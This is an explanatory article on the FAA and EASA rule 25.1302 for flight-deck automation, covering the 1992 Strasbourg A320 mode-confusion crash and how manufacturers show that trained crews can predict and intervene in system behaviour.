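# Certifying Automated Systems for Human Use: What Crews Must Understand About System Behaviour

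## Background: certification, crews and automation

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, a government authority has to approve the design. As part of that approval, the manufacturer has to show that pilots can safely use the autopilots, flight computers and displays on the flight deck. Since 2006 in Europe and 2013 in the United States, a specific rule has required automated equipment to behave in ways that a trained crew can predict and act on. The crew need not know the equipment's internal logic. Regulators came to this position slowly, after a series of accidents in which qualified pilots misread what their automation was doing.

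### Who approves what

A type certificate records the authority's approval of a design and covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design. A supplemental type certificate covers a later modification, such as a new set of displays. The applicant for a certificate is usually the manufacturer. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. EASA took over this work in the early 2000s from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an association of national regulators. The FAA publishes its airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes as Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and EASA publishes its own as CS-25. The applicant must produce evidence for each paragraph of the standards that applies. The authority then decides whether the evidence is good enough, a decision known as a "finding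 of compliance".

A rule in Part 25 or CS-25 states what the design must achieve, and guidance describes one way of showing that it does. The FAA issues its guidance as advisory circulars (AC), and EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance (AMC) in a separate book of CS-25. The FAA's circular for the rule on crews and equipment, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), describes itself as "neither mandatory nor regulatory". An applicant may propose another method and use it if the FAA approves it. The FAA can also ask for more evidence or for design changes if it comes to believe that following the circular would not produce a compliant design.

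New rules reach the existing fleet slowly. In the preamble to its 2013 rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, the FAA explained that a change to an already certified aircraft must meet later rules only if the change is significant, the rules bear on the parts it affects, and compliance would be practical and add materially to safety. Garmin, an avionics maker, pointed out in its comments that manufacturers had certified very few wholly new aircraft since 2006, and that most projects were changes to old ones.

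Pilots' licences and airlines' training programmes fall under different regulations from aircraft design. The design rules assume a qualified flight crew, meaning one that an airline has trained and checked on the equipment. Much of what follows depends on how reliable that assumption is.

### One button at Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The commission of investigation described the circumstances in its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (French Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993). The crew had planned a different approach, learned that it would mean a delay, and accepted one that relied on a radio beacon giving direction and distance but no descent path. They therefore had to set the descent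 themselves. The captain read a slope of 5.5% from the chart and correctly converted it to 3.3 degrees. At normal approach speed, that slope requires a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300.

The crew likely confused two settings on a small panel below the windscreen. The A320's autopilot accepted a descent command as either a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident, describes how pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between them with a pushbutton. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33" because the window showed hundreds of feet. A pilot who wanted the angle but had vertical speed active would have seen the digits he expected, and the only signs of the mistake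 would have been the missing decimal point and a small label beside the digits.

Each of those settings is a mode, a state in which a system responds to inputs in one particular way. The same turn of the knob meant one thing in vertical speed mode and something very different in flight path angle mode. A pilot relies on a mental model of the system to predict what it will do next. The captain's arithmetic suggests that he understood what a flight path angle was. If the likely explanation is right, his mental model was wrong only about which mode was active at that moment.

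Researchers use the term "automation surprise" when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The term can mislead, because the operator may not notice. In the Strasbourg crash, the cockpit voice recorder recorded no explicit remark about any anomaly in the aircraft's performance. According to the FAA's account, the captain said something about watching the descent roughly 30 seconds after it began, and the aircraft hit the ground about 15 seconds later.

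The FAA describes the mode error as highly probable but not conclusively established. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission did not have enough data to establish the sequence of events directly, so it built a tree of every possible cause of the steep descent and eliminated those it could. The tree first separated cases in which the aircraft responded normally to the crew's commands from cases in which it did not. It then divided unintended commands by whether the crew knew the mode but misread the value, forgot to change the mode, or made a mistake while changing it. The recorded data showed that the autopilot was "almost certainly" holding a heading and a vertical speed. The commission kept two explanations, judging confusion over the mode or the displayed value quite probable and a fault in the control panel very improbable.

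Other things besides the panel were wrong that night. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320. Less than half a minute after the controller cleared him for the final approach, he had called for flaps, changed heading, started the descent and called for the landing gear. The two pilots, who had never flown together, hardly spoke and left out required call-outs. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require. Even so, the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the commission's finding that the ergonomic design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed to the creation of the accident situation". The manufacturer later changed the window so that it shows a vertical speed as "-3300". Flight International reported that a French court acquitted Airbus's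 former chief engineer of charges relating to the aircraft's design.

Victor Riley, a human factors specialist writing in Aviation Today in 2004, used Strasbourg as his example of a design-related error. He counted three cues to the active mode besides the label (a different flight director symbol, a slight change to a line on the navigation display, and the decimal point) and thought the crew might have missed them because they were using a head-up display. The FAA's proposal for the new rule, published in the Federal Register (2011), later gave a working definition of the term as an error in some way attributable to, or related to, the design of the controls, the behaviour of the equipment or the information presented. An error can meet this definition and still be the pilot's, so calling it design-related does not settle who was to blame. The idea is much older than computers, and Riley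 traces it to bomber pilots of the Second World War who raised the landing gear instead of the flaps after landing because the two handles sat together and felt alike.

For the A320's certification, the JAA imposed a special condition, an extra requirement written for novel features. It required the autopilot to indicate the active mode to the crew by something better than the position of a button. The A320 did display its active mode, but the part of the condition that the FAA quotes does not address whether a hurried crew might mistake one mode indication for another.

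### The report of 1996

The FAA formed a team in response to the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, rather than the one at Strasbourg. At Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot worked against each other, and 264 people died. The team had members from the FAA's own services, NASA and the JAA, and advisers from three American universities. While the team was working, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, and an MD-80 of the same airline clipped treetops short of the runway at Bradley airport in Connecticut.

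The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) covered highly automated types from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Accidents are too rare to expose every weakness, so the FAA's team also studied incidents, pilots' confidential reports and difficulties in training. The team acknowledged that automated airliners had a better safety record than the generation before them. But pilots kept describing automation surprises, asking why the automation had done something, what it was doing now and what it would do next. The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it covered, so the problem is hard to attribute to one manufacturer's design.

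Learmount reported in the trade press that the team found pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it worked, and that it criticised both training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. The team wanted better training and wanted authorities to examine the designs. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 January 1997 vol 288 cc765-6W* (1997) records a British minister telling Parliament that there were 51 recommendations. According to FlightGlobal, one was to evaluate flight decks during certification for their susceptibility to design-induced error.

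### What the older rules left out

Part 25 and CS-25 already had a good deal to say about cockpits. In 1999 the FAA and the JAA set up a joint Human Factors Harmonization Working Group, with industry members, to find out whether it was enough. The group compared the existing rules and guidance with what research and service experience had taught about crew error, and identified 33 deficiencies serious enough to justify a change. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004), which built on the group's final report of June 2004, goes through the gaps:

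| Existing paragraph | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 25.771(a) | Pilots must be able to work without unreasonable concentration or fatigue | Criteria for presenting information |
| 25.777(a) | Location of controls | Everything about a control except its location |
| 25.777(b) and 25.779 | Direction in which controls move | Cursor devices and functions inside on-screen menus |
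| 25.1523 and Appendix D | Workload | Any purpose beyond fixing the minimum number of crew |

No paragraph in the rules explicitly required that the crew have the controls and information they need for their tasks. EASA considered the general paragraphs so broad that a determined applicant could use them to defend a poor design, since phrases such as "intended function" had no standard interpretation. Workload was the main human factor in the rules, but assessing workload would not have caught the problem with the Strasbourg panel, because switching between the two modes took only one press.

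Authorities had sometimes approved a design feature they knew led crews into error, on the grounds that training or procedures would take care of the risk. EASA wrote in 2004 that this "can often be inappropriate"; the FAA wrote slightly more mildly, in its Federal Register proposal, that it "may be inappropriate". Neither agency argued the point at length, but most of the reasons are in their documents. Training makes errors rarer but does not eliminate them, since even trained, checked and alert crews make them. Cessna also told the FAA that manufacturers nearly always seek approval of the aircraft before any authority has accepted a training programme, and often before they have chosen a training provider. An authority that accepts a confusing design because of training is then relying on a course that does not yet exist. Strasbourg suggests that even a good course would not always be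 enough, because an instructor can teach the difference between the two modes, but only the equipment could show the crew which mode was active in the last minute before impact.

Both EASA and the FAA wanted to manage error through a balance of design, training and procedures. EASA found no safety justification for managing error entirely through design, and the FAA warned that trying to do so could create new risks. The FAA gave the example of engine controls with so many guards and interlocks that a crew could no longer reliably shut down an engine in the time available.

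### From proposal to rule

The working group spent more than a year trying to write a rule with crew error as its central objective. The approach was appealing because the accident studies focused on error. EASA cited Boeing's count, in which investigators named crew error as a major factor in 67% of 139 jet accidents between 1993 and 2002. That figure covers crew errors of every kind and gives no separate share for design. But the draft rule would have required applicants to prove that errors could not occur. It also seemed to regulate crews more than equipment, and it encouraged calculations of the probability of human error, for which the group knew no sound method.

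EASA followed the group in choosing a rule about design attributes known to affect error: the controls, the information, the behaviour of the system, and the means of catching mistakes. It admitted that a list of attributes may miss problems that a rule about error itself would have covered. The advantage was that the applicant and the authority could both inspect the attributes they were arguing about.

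Meanwhile, from March 2001, the JAA used an interim policy to attach a special condition on human factors to novel flight decks, including those of the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 7E7, later the 787. EASA adopted the permanent paragraph, CS 25.1302, in 2006 with Amendment 3 to CS-25. The FAA proposed its counterpart, § 25.1302, in February 2011 and published the final rule on 3 May 2013, effective 2 July.

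Six organisations commented on the American proposal and none opposed it. Cessna came closest to opposing it, calling the criteria "highly subjective" and predicting that officials would disagree about them. The FAA replied that disagreement came from having no criteria at all, and that the methods would improve with practice. It reasoned that the rule would add no cost, and acknowledged that it would add no safety benefit, because manufacturers already met or intended to meet the identical European rule. Garmin, however, claimed that very few applicants had "truly complied" with the European rule.

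The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA's advisory committee and an industry safety team had begun a study to update the 1996 report. The resulting PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered 29 findings and 18 recommendations on modern flight deck systems in September 2013, two months after § 25.1302 took effect.

The 1996 team found that some pilots did not understand their automation well enough. Regulators responded mainly by setting requirements for the equipment. They did not specify what pilots must know about how it works, which leaves open how much the person in charge of a machine must know about it.

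## What the rule requires: predictable behaviour, not knowledge of the code

The rule has an American version, § 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations, and a European version, CS 25.1302. On 6 August 2026 the US government's online edition, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, showed no amendment since 2013, and the FAA lists its circular on the rule as active. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European text and its guidance. The two versions differ in a few phrases, but paragraph (c), on the behaviour of equipment, is the same in both.

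### The paragraphs around (c)

The rule applies to equipment that the crew uses to fly the aircraft from their normal seats. It does not cover maintenance circuit breakers. It also excludes the portable computers that pilots carry for charts and manuals, because the FAA does not regard them as part of the certified design. For the equipment it covers, the applicant must show that a trained crew can safely perform all the tasks that the equipment's intended function involves.

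Some of those tasks involve operating the equipment, such as entering a route into the flight management system, the computer that stores the flight plan and guides the aircraft along it. The FAA also counts tasks that the equipment only supports, such as using a marker on the speed display to stay above a minimum speed. Since the tasks follow from the intended function, the applicant has to state that function precisely. Claiming that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, because a terrain map and a primary flight display both do that in quite different ways.

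The crew must also be able to perform these tasks when something has failed. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to write "normal and non-normal conditions" into the rule. The FAA declined, saying the rule was general and already applied to both.

Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that the crew needs for its tasks. Cessna feared that manufacturers would have to describe every function of a flight management system in the flight manual. The FAA replied that a major purpose of the rule is to ensure that the installed systems, rather than the manual, give the crew the information they need.

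Paragraph (b) requires those controls and that information to be clear and unambiguous, precise enough for the task, and as easy to reach as its urgency and frequency demand. They should not be too precise either, because needless digits make a number harder to read. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be aware of the effects of their own actions. The aircraft maker Raytheon wanted the word "feedback" here instead of "awareness". EASA refused, explaining in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* that "feedback" did not cover matters such as whether the information attracts attention. At Strasbourg, for example, the A320's panel gave feedback on the active mode, but the crew probably never became aware of it.

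Paragraph (d) accepts that trained crews will still make mistakes with well-designed equipment. As far as practicable, the design must let them manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. It can do so in several ways, which EASA puts in a rough order of preference:

- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The crew can see the effects of the error, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
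- Guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error, or the system's own logic prevents its effects.

The paragraph does not cover lapses in manual flying skill. The American text also lists malice, recklessness and violence as exceptions, while the European text excludes them by assuming that the crew acts "in good faith". A deliberate act can still be an error made in good faith. The FAA gives the example of a crew that ignores a valid alert because they think it is a nuisance alert. If the system has produced many false alerts before, the FAA treats that as the underlying design deficiency.

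### Behaviour and functional logic

Under paragraph (c), "operationally-relevant" behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". Raytheon asked EASA to delete both requirements. It argued that paragraph (b) already dealt with ambiguity and that the intervention clause repeated paragraph (a). It also thought that "predictable", if read strictly, could be impossible to satisfy, because equipment responds to traffic and to conditions outside the aircraft, and nobody can predict which component will fail next.

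EASA kept the paragraph. It answered that (a) and (b) deal with the interface, meaning the controls and information themselves, whereas (c) deals with how the crew and the automation interact. It also rewrote the guidance to address the worry about prediction. In the published version, EASA explains that a crew must be able to retain enough information about what the system will do, as a result of their action or a changing situation, to operate it safely "under foreseeable circumstances". This prediction is conditional. A pilot must know how the autopilot will respond if a gust of wind comes, but need not foresee the gust. Raytheon's objection is much weaker on that reading.

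It is harder to say how predictable a behaviour has to be. Honeywell, an avionics maker, asked for definitions of 17 terms, including "predictable" and "unambiguous", and EASA promised guidance only "where practical". Cessna raised a deeper difficulty with the phrase "clear and unambiguous" in paragraph (b), and it applies equally to (c). Presumably no designer or regulator thought the controls involved in past accidents were ambiguous when they were certified, and the ambiguity became visible only in hindsight. EASA rejected this reasoning and answered that a structured method would avoid subjective judgement by one individual. That is a fair response to concerns about inconsistent judges, but a weaker one to Cessna's objection, because several people who follow the same method can still overlook the same thing.

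The phrase "operationally relevant" limits what the crew has to predict. The FAA defines such behaviour as the combined effect of a system's operating logic, controls and displays on what the crew perceives. It distinguishes this from the functional logic, the internal rules or code that produce the behaviour. In its example of a software-run control system, the crew needs to know the system's limitations and how to use it, but "does not need to know the actual computer code".

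Hardly anyone would ask a pilot to read code, but there is a good deal of logic between the code and what the pilot sees, including the conditions under which an autopilot changes modes, the limits at which it disengages, and the inputs it ignores. The FAA circular exempts the crew from knowing "much of" the functional logic, so they may still need to know some of it. EASA comes closer to defining how much, by counting behaviour as relevant to the extent that the crew needs to know it to plan actions or operate the system. The crew's tasks therefore determine how much of the logic they must know, and those tasks come from the manufacturer's own statement of intended function.

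The manufacturer is also still responsible for logic that the crew does not need to know. The FAA wants designers to consider the logic and the interface together, because the logic alone can harm the crew's performance. A well-drawn display will not make an autopilot predictable if nobody can follow how it changes modes.

### What "why" means

Both agencies explain "predictable and unambiguous" as meaning that a qualified crew must be able to know "what the system is doing and why". An example from the FAA suggests that "why" means something narrower than a full explanation, which would have to go down to the computer's code. In the example, an autopilot's response to the selection of a new mode can depend on the mode already active. The design must then avoid ambiguity about the result of anything the crew might select.

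Take an invented autopilot with a button marked "level change". If the autopilot is holding an altitude, pressing the button starts a climb or descent to whatever altitude the pilot has dialled in. If the autopilot is following the approach path to a runway, pressing the button does nothing. Now suppose that a controller breaks off an approach and tells the crew to climb. The pilot dials in the new altitude and presses the button, but the aircraft continues to descend. The pilot wants to know why, and someone could give three different answers:

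| Kind of answer | Example | What it does for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Approach mode is active, and the button has no effect in that mode | Tells the pilot to leave approach mode first |
| Purpose | The designers wanted to stop a stray press from spoiling an approach | Makes the condition easier to remember |
| Implementation | A software routine checks the active mode and discards the input | Adds nothing the pilot can use |

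The pilot can predict the next response and change it only by knowing the condition. The FAA's expectations for intervention, under the second half of paragraph (c), also concern conditions and results. In the FAA's example, air traffic control issues a new altitude clearance. The crew needs to know which mode is active, what means of complying the aircraft's present state allows, how to select one, and how to tell that it is working. The FAA's list of what displays should show is consistent with this reading. It covers what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next, but has no separate entry for how it decided.

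The condition "the button has no effect in approach mode" is a rule that an engineer wrote into the system's functional logic. Crews therefore need to know the part of that logic that links the states they can recognise and the inputs they can make to the responses they will get.

An applicant could not certify the invented autopilot as it stands. The FAA wants a clear indication whenever a system rejects an input. It also advises that the action needed to engage or disengage an autopilot mode should not depend on the mode the system is in, because such differences invite errors. EASA adds that the action should not depend on the settings of other controls or the state of other systems either. The best remedy for a complicated condition is therefore to remove it, so that the crew has less to remember.

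The FAA and EASA guidance both use the Strasbourg panel as an example, though neither names the accident. The FAA writes that the crew must clearly understand that they "can set either vertical speed or flight path angle" with one control. EASA writes that the crew should have no confusion when using such a selector, which is better because it also covers a pilot who knows both settings but is wrong about which one is active.

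The guidance on intervention is thinner. In its comments on the European draft, the FAA called this material probably incomplete and wanted criteria, such as a list of design features known to help or hinder crews in intervening. Eight years later, the FAA still left applicants to propose how they would show that a crew could intervene safely.

### "Understandable" and "transparent"

In one passage of the circular, the FAA writes that relevant behaviour must be "understandable, predictable, unambiguous, and supportive of flightcrew tasks". The rule itself uses only "predictable" and "unambiguous". EASA also adds "understandable" in its guidance. The addition has no legal force, but it suggests what the agencies had in mind. A pilot could memorise the invented autopilot's responses as a table of modes and results, and predict its behaviour without understanding it, but only in situations the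 table covers. An applicant who met the rule's wording but ignored "understandable" would have a defensible case on paper, but the crew would be less prepared for other situations.

The FAA writes that functional logic is "normally transparent to the flightcrew", meaning that the crew does not see it. In discussions of artificial intelligence, "transparent" usually means the opposite, that people can inspect a system's workings. EASA goes further than the FAA and writes that the logic the crew need not know "should be" transparent to them, which makes hiding it part of good design.

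Both senses of "transparency" appeared in the same European consultation. Honeywell asked whether one passage was meant to provide "visibility or transparency" of system behaviour so that the crew could intervene in time, and EASA accepted its request for clearer wording. The two usages are compatible in substance because Honeywell wanted crews to see the system's behaviour, not the logic that the guidance keeps out of view. But a reader who applies the AI sense to the FAA's sentence will conclude that pilots can normally inspect the logic of their autopilots, which is the opposite of what the FAA wrote.

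### Predictable to a trained crew

The whole rule assumes a qualified crew, which weakens the requirement that behaviour be predictable. People can predict almost any regular behaviour once they have learned the pattern. A manufacturer could leave an odd mode change in the design, have instructors teach it, and claim that qualified crews can predict it.

In its guidance, the FAA asks for simple designs and warns more than once against using training to excuse a known source of error. An applicant that seeks approval before an authority has accepted a training programme should record any novel, complex or highly integrated features, and any assumptions it made that could affect training time or procedures. The FAA told Cessna that it need not work out the effect on training time itself. The FAA also does not want the design to make up for poor training.

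EASA's word "retain" may be the most useful check, because it makes memory part of the test. A behaviour with fifty exceptions is not predictable in the guidance's sense if an ordinary trained crew cannot keep them in mind during a busy approach, even if the behaviour is regular and the manual describes every exception.

### The systems that paragraph (c) leaves out

In the circular, the FAA adds another limit that is not in the text of the rule. It excludes "automatic systems" from paragraph (c). These systems run by themselves or have only an on-off switch, and they need very little or no attention from the crew, unlike automated systems such as the flight management system. The FAA's examples are the full authority digital engine control, which is a computer that regulates an engine in response to the thrust lever, and the yaw damper, which moves the rudder to suppress side-to-side swaying.

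This makes sense because a yaw damper, for example, makes small corrections continually, and a pilot would gain nothing from trying to predict each one. Other sections of Part 25 still cover automatic systems. One is § 25.1309, which requires safety analysis and warnings that let the crew correct an unsafe condition.

Functions outside paragraph (c) are not assessed for whether a crew can predict their behaviour. EASA told Cessna that examining scenarios under 25.1302 might uncover errors that the system analysis under 25.1309 could not have identified in advance. For a function outside paragraph (c), that chance to discover errors is lost.

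The FAA sorts systems by how much the crew interacts with them, but the danger depends on what the crew must do if a function misbehaves. A function might move the flight controls by itself, but only in a rare condition. The crew has no task connected with it in normal flight, so it looks automatic. If a faulty sensor triggers it at the wrong moment, the crew must recognise what is moving the controls and stop it in time. The FAA told the pilots' union that the rule covers non-normal conditions, so these crew tasks bring the function under paragraph (c). A designer who thought only of normal flight would have left it out. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a function of roughly this kind.

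EASA adds fly-by-wire systems to the examples of automatic systems, but the FAA does not. These systems do not seem to fit the description "very limited or no human interaction". A fly-by-wire system carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces through computers, so the pilot interacts with it throughout manual flight. On many aircraft, the computers also respond differently to the same stick movement after certain failures, which is a change of mode by the ordinary definition.

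The legal basis for excluding automatic systems is also uncertain. The exclusion rests on guidance alone, yet the FAA had insisted in its comments on the European draft that guidance cannot change what a rule requires, and had objected to a passage that it thought did so. The best defence is that a truly automatic system has no behaviour relevant to the crew's tasks, so paragraph (c) would not apply to it anyway. Under that argument, labelling a function "automatic" is not enough, and the applicant has to show that no foreseeable failure would give the crew a task to perform. This is easy to miss because the FAA has applicants begin by identifying the systems that involve crew interaction, and a function set aside at that point is not examined further under paragraph (c).

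## How a manufacturer shows that a crew can understand the system

The FAA circular describes four steps. The applicant first sorts the features of the flight deck into those that crews interact with and those that they do not. The applicant then rates how integrated, complex and novel each feature is, finds the rules that apply to it, and chooses what evidence to produce.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a function called auto-descent to its autopilot. The pilot presses a button during the cruise, and the aircraft later starts descending by itself at a point the flight management system has calculated. It then follows a fixed path towards the airport with the engines near idle. In a strong tailwind, the aircraft may be unable to stay on that path without exceeding a speed limit. If so, auto-descent leaves the path and holds the limiting speed, so the aircraft ends up higher than planned.

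### From a list of features to a plan

The applicant first describes what auto-descent is for and what the crew must do when using it. The pilots must arm the function, check that the descent starts where they expect, notice if the aircraft leaves the path, and lose any extra height, perhaps by extending the speed brakes. They must also be able to level off when a controller asks them to.

The FAA wants this description to be about as detailed as a pilot's handbook. It also asks applicants what other information they expect the crew to use, and what abilities they assume beyond those required by the training and operating rules. For example, auto-descent needs a good wind forecast in the flight management system, because a bad one puts the start of the descent in the wrong place. If the designers expect pilots to notice a small label change within a few seconds, they should write that down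 too.

The manufacturer next rates the function for integration, complexity and novelty. Integration is the extent to which systems depend on one another in ways that affect how the crew operates the aircraft. Complexity is how complicated the function is for the crew, such as how many items are on a display or how many modes are on one knob, so a function with a lot of code can still count as simple. The FAA's test for novelty is whether the technology works in a new way, needs new procedures, gives the crew a new way of interacting with a system, or changes the crew's job. Auto-descent would rate high on integration because it ties together the autopilot, the engines and the flight management system. It is also fairly novel if pilots of the manufacturer's earlier aircraft started every descent themselves.

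The FAA sets no numerical scale for these ratings. The ratings help the applicant and the FAA agree on which features need extra scrutiny, and a feature that is new but simple usually needs less than one that is both new and complex. An applicant has some incentive to play down novelty, since a lower rating means less work, so accurate ratings depend in large part on how well the FAA's specialists know the design.

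In the third step, the applicant lists the requirements for each feature. Auto-descent has to meet § 25.1302, the rule on autopilots (§ 25.1329), the rules on the location and marking of controls, and the rule on workload and minimum crew (§ 25.1523). In the fourth step, the applicant chooses a means of compliance for each requirement of each feature and enters it in a matrix. The FAA may agree in advance to count a particular analysis or trial towards approval, which it calls "certification credit".

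All this takes time and money. Airbus complained in its comments on the European draft, which EASA published, that human factors demonstrations are "usually heavy and costly". To limit the cost, the FAA has applicants involve it early, before they invest in a feature that it may reject.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A statement of similarity saves the most work. The applicant describes a feature the authority has already approved and shows that the new one matches it physically, logically and in use. The auto-descent button might qualify if it is identical to buttons on an earlier aircraft that crews have used without trouble. But the FAA warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck. The argument also depends on the quality of the earlier approval, and many existing designs predate § 25.1302.

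A design description can consist of drawings, a written account of the layout, or a statement of the design philosophy. Drawings can be enough to show where the button is. A philosophy might require every automatic mode change to appear in the same place on the display, and the applicant can show that auto-descent follows it. The FAA will not usually accept a philosophy as the only evidence, which is reasonable because tired pilots can still overlook a consistent display.

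Analysis can provide more evidence without putting anyone in a cockpit. Engineers can calculate whether pilots of different heights can see an instrument, or list every condition that makes auto-descent leave its path and check what the display shows in each. Formal models can make this search exhaustive. The weak point of analysis is its assumptions about people. The FAA may ask the applicant to validate its software tools, or to justify applying older research to the new design.

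The applicant runs evaluations with pilots in a mock-up, on a laboratory bench, in a simulator or in an aircraft. The equipment does not have to match the final design and an official is generally not present, so the applicant can start early, while changes are still inexpensive. But an applicant cannot learn from a bench with only an autopilot panel and two screens whether a crew will notice auto-descent leaving its path while they are also talking to a controller and preparing the approach. The FAA expects evidence from such partial set-ups to become less useful as flight decks become more integrated.

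A test resembles an evaluation, but the equipment must conform to the design that the applicant wants approved, and in the FAA's description a certifying official is present. Flight tests are the most realistic and give the applicant the least control. The manufacturer cannot choose the strength of a tailwind, and some failures are too dangerous to produce in the air. The FAA mentions "demonstrations" alongside evaluations and tests but does not describe them as a separate means. The word seems to cover any trial that an applicant uses to show that something works.

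Part of the matrix for auto-descent might look like this:

| What the applicant must show | Rule | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots can find and reach the button | § 25.777 | Similarity, checked in a mock-up |
| Pilots can read the new label in bright sun | § 25.1302(b) | Bench test |
| Crews can tell whether the aircraft is following the path or holding the speed | § 25.1302(c) | Analysis of mode changes, simulator evaluations, simulator test |
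| Crews can level off at a new altitude in time | § 25.1302(c) | Simulator test, confirmed in flight |
| Crews can catch a wrong altitude setting | § 25.1302(d) | Error analysis, simulator evaluations |
| The workload is acceptable | § 25.1523 | Simulator and flight tests |

The FAA and EASA have disagreed about how much an evaluation should count, according to *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, a paper from CATA, a joint group of the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. In Europe, applicants mostly show that crews can understand a system through repeated evaluations during development. The FAA prefers to keep the right to evaluate the final, fully conforming system. In extreme cases, the whole finding could rest on a single evaluation at the end, when a confused crew would mean redesigning a finished flight deck. The four authorities now agree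 that a strategy based on one test is generally not acceptable. If the authority in charge of a project endorses a method from a closed paper of this kind, the other three will accept it, according to EASA's *Certification Authorities for Transport Airplanes (CATA)*.

### Who sits in the simulator

People differ too much for one crew to be enough. The four authorities require three to five crews, one of which can come from the authority, for a set of trials, and recommend as many as practicable. The crews fly realistic scenarios with events likely to provoke a mistake or misunderstanding, and aren't told beforehand which events to expect. For auto-descent, the tailwind might be stronger than forecast, and a radio call might arrive just as the aircraft leaves its path.

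A trained observer watches for errors and also for hesitation, doubt and difficulty in finding information, which EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* covers in its definition of a "design-related human performance issue". Afterwards the observer asks the pilots what they intended and how they reasoned. CATA does not accept questionnaires alone, because crews are not necessarily aware of all their errors. The Strasbourg crew, for example, had not noticed their confusion.

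The authorities ask for crews who represent future users but leave much of the selection to the applicant. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, has tried to provide the missing guidance. In its review of the recommendations that followed the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, it made 15 of its own, including one on choosing pilots and another on analysing errors (GAMA, 2023).

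GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) describes airline pilots as the closest match to the people who will use the equipment. Manufacturers' test pilots know how to find faults, but those who helped develop the design or write the scenarios should not take part as subjects. GAMA wants the sample to include pilots near the minimum hours for the type, pilots with more than 3,000 hours, and a mix of captains and first officers. Where culture or language could affect the result, it suggests including at least two or three backgrounds if practicable. It also recommends drawing both crew members from the same airline, so that differences in company procedures do not affect the result.

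Three to five two-pilot crews are only six to ten people, which is very few to cover all of that. Total flying hours can also be misleading. The captain in the Strasbourg accident would have counted as highly experienced, although he was fairly new to the A320.

GAMA and the authorities want crews trained before the trial, so that nobody can blame an error on ignorance of the equipment. But a pilot who learned the exceptions to auto-descent the day before the trial will remember them better than an airline pilot who learned them eight months ago and has rarely met them since. A trial straight after training is therefore a poor measure of whether crews can retain what they need to know, as EASA expects them to.

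### Why there is no pass mark

The FAA does not specify how many errors crews may make in these trials. It states that no validated method reliably predicts the probability of crew errors, or all the sequences of events that might surround them, and that criteria for error frequency are "not feasible". An applicant may still try a quantitative approach, but would have to show that it is valid.

For equipment, by contrast, § 25.1309 requires that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be, down to about one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. Engineers can support such figures because they can measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nothing links the failures, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The same calculation does not work for two pilots, because both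 may be looking at the same misleading display.

A simulator trial cannot supply the missing error rate either. Suppose that one crew in a hundred would fail to notice auto-descent leaving its path. In a trial with five crews, all five would notice about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), so the trial would very probably miss the problem. Even if one crew in five would fail to notice, all five would notice about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 45%. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without an error.

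Another reason the FAA is cautious about an evaluation without errors is that the scenarios may have been too simple, incomplete or unrepresentative. Testing more crews would not fix this. If the simulated tailwind is never strong enough to push auto-descent off its path, the manufacturer will learn nothing about how crews handle the most confusing part of the design, however many of them fly the scenario without errors.

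Errors are more informative, because a single one proves that the error is possible, but they also need interpretation. The FAA accepts that an error may mean that the design, procedures or training need to change, that the scenario was unrealistically hard, or that the crew had too little training before the trial. Applicants have an incentive to favour the last two explanations, so the FAA wants them to state their objectives and assumptions before the trial. This makes it harder to claim afterwards that the scenario was unfair.

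The authority judges each finding instead of setting a pass mark. CATA requires applicants to fix or mitigate problems that breach a rule or could affect safety. Other problems may remain if the applicant justifies and documents them and the authority has assessed them. These judgements could be inconsistent, as Cessna feared, but a numerical limit based on five crews would be arbitrary and falsely precise.

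The failure rates allowed for equipment also depend on assumptions about people, because the analyst has to assume how the crew will respond to a failure to decide how severe it is. An optimistic assumption makes the failure look milder, and the rules then allow it to happen more often. After the 737 MAX accidents exposed assumptions of this kind, EASA proposed a method for checking them, as described in FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification*.

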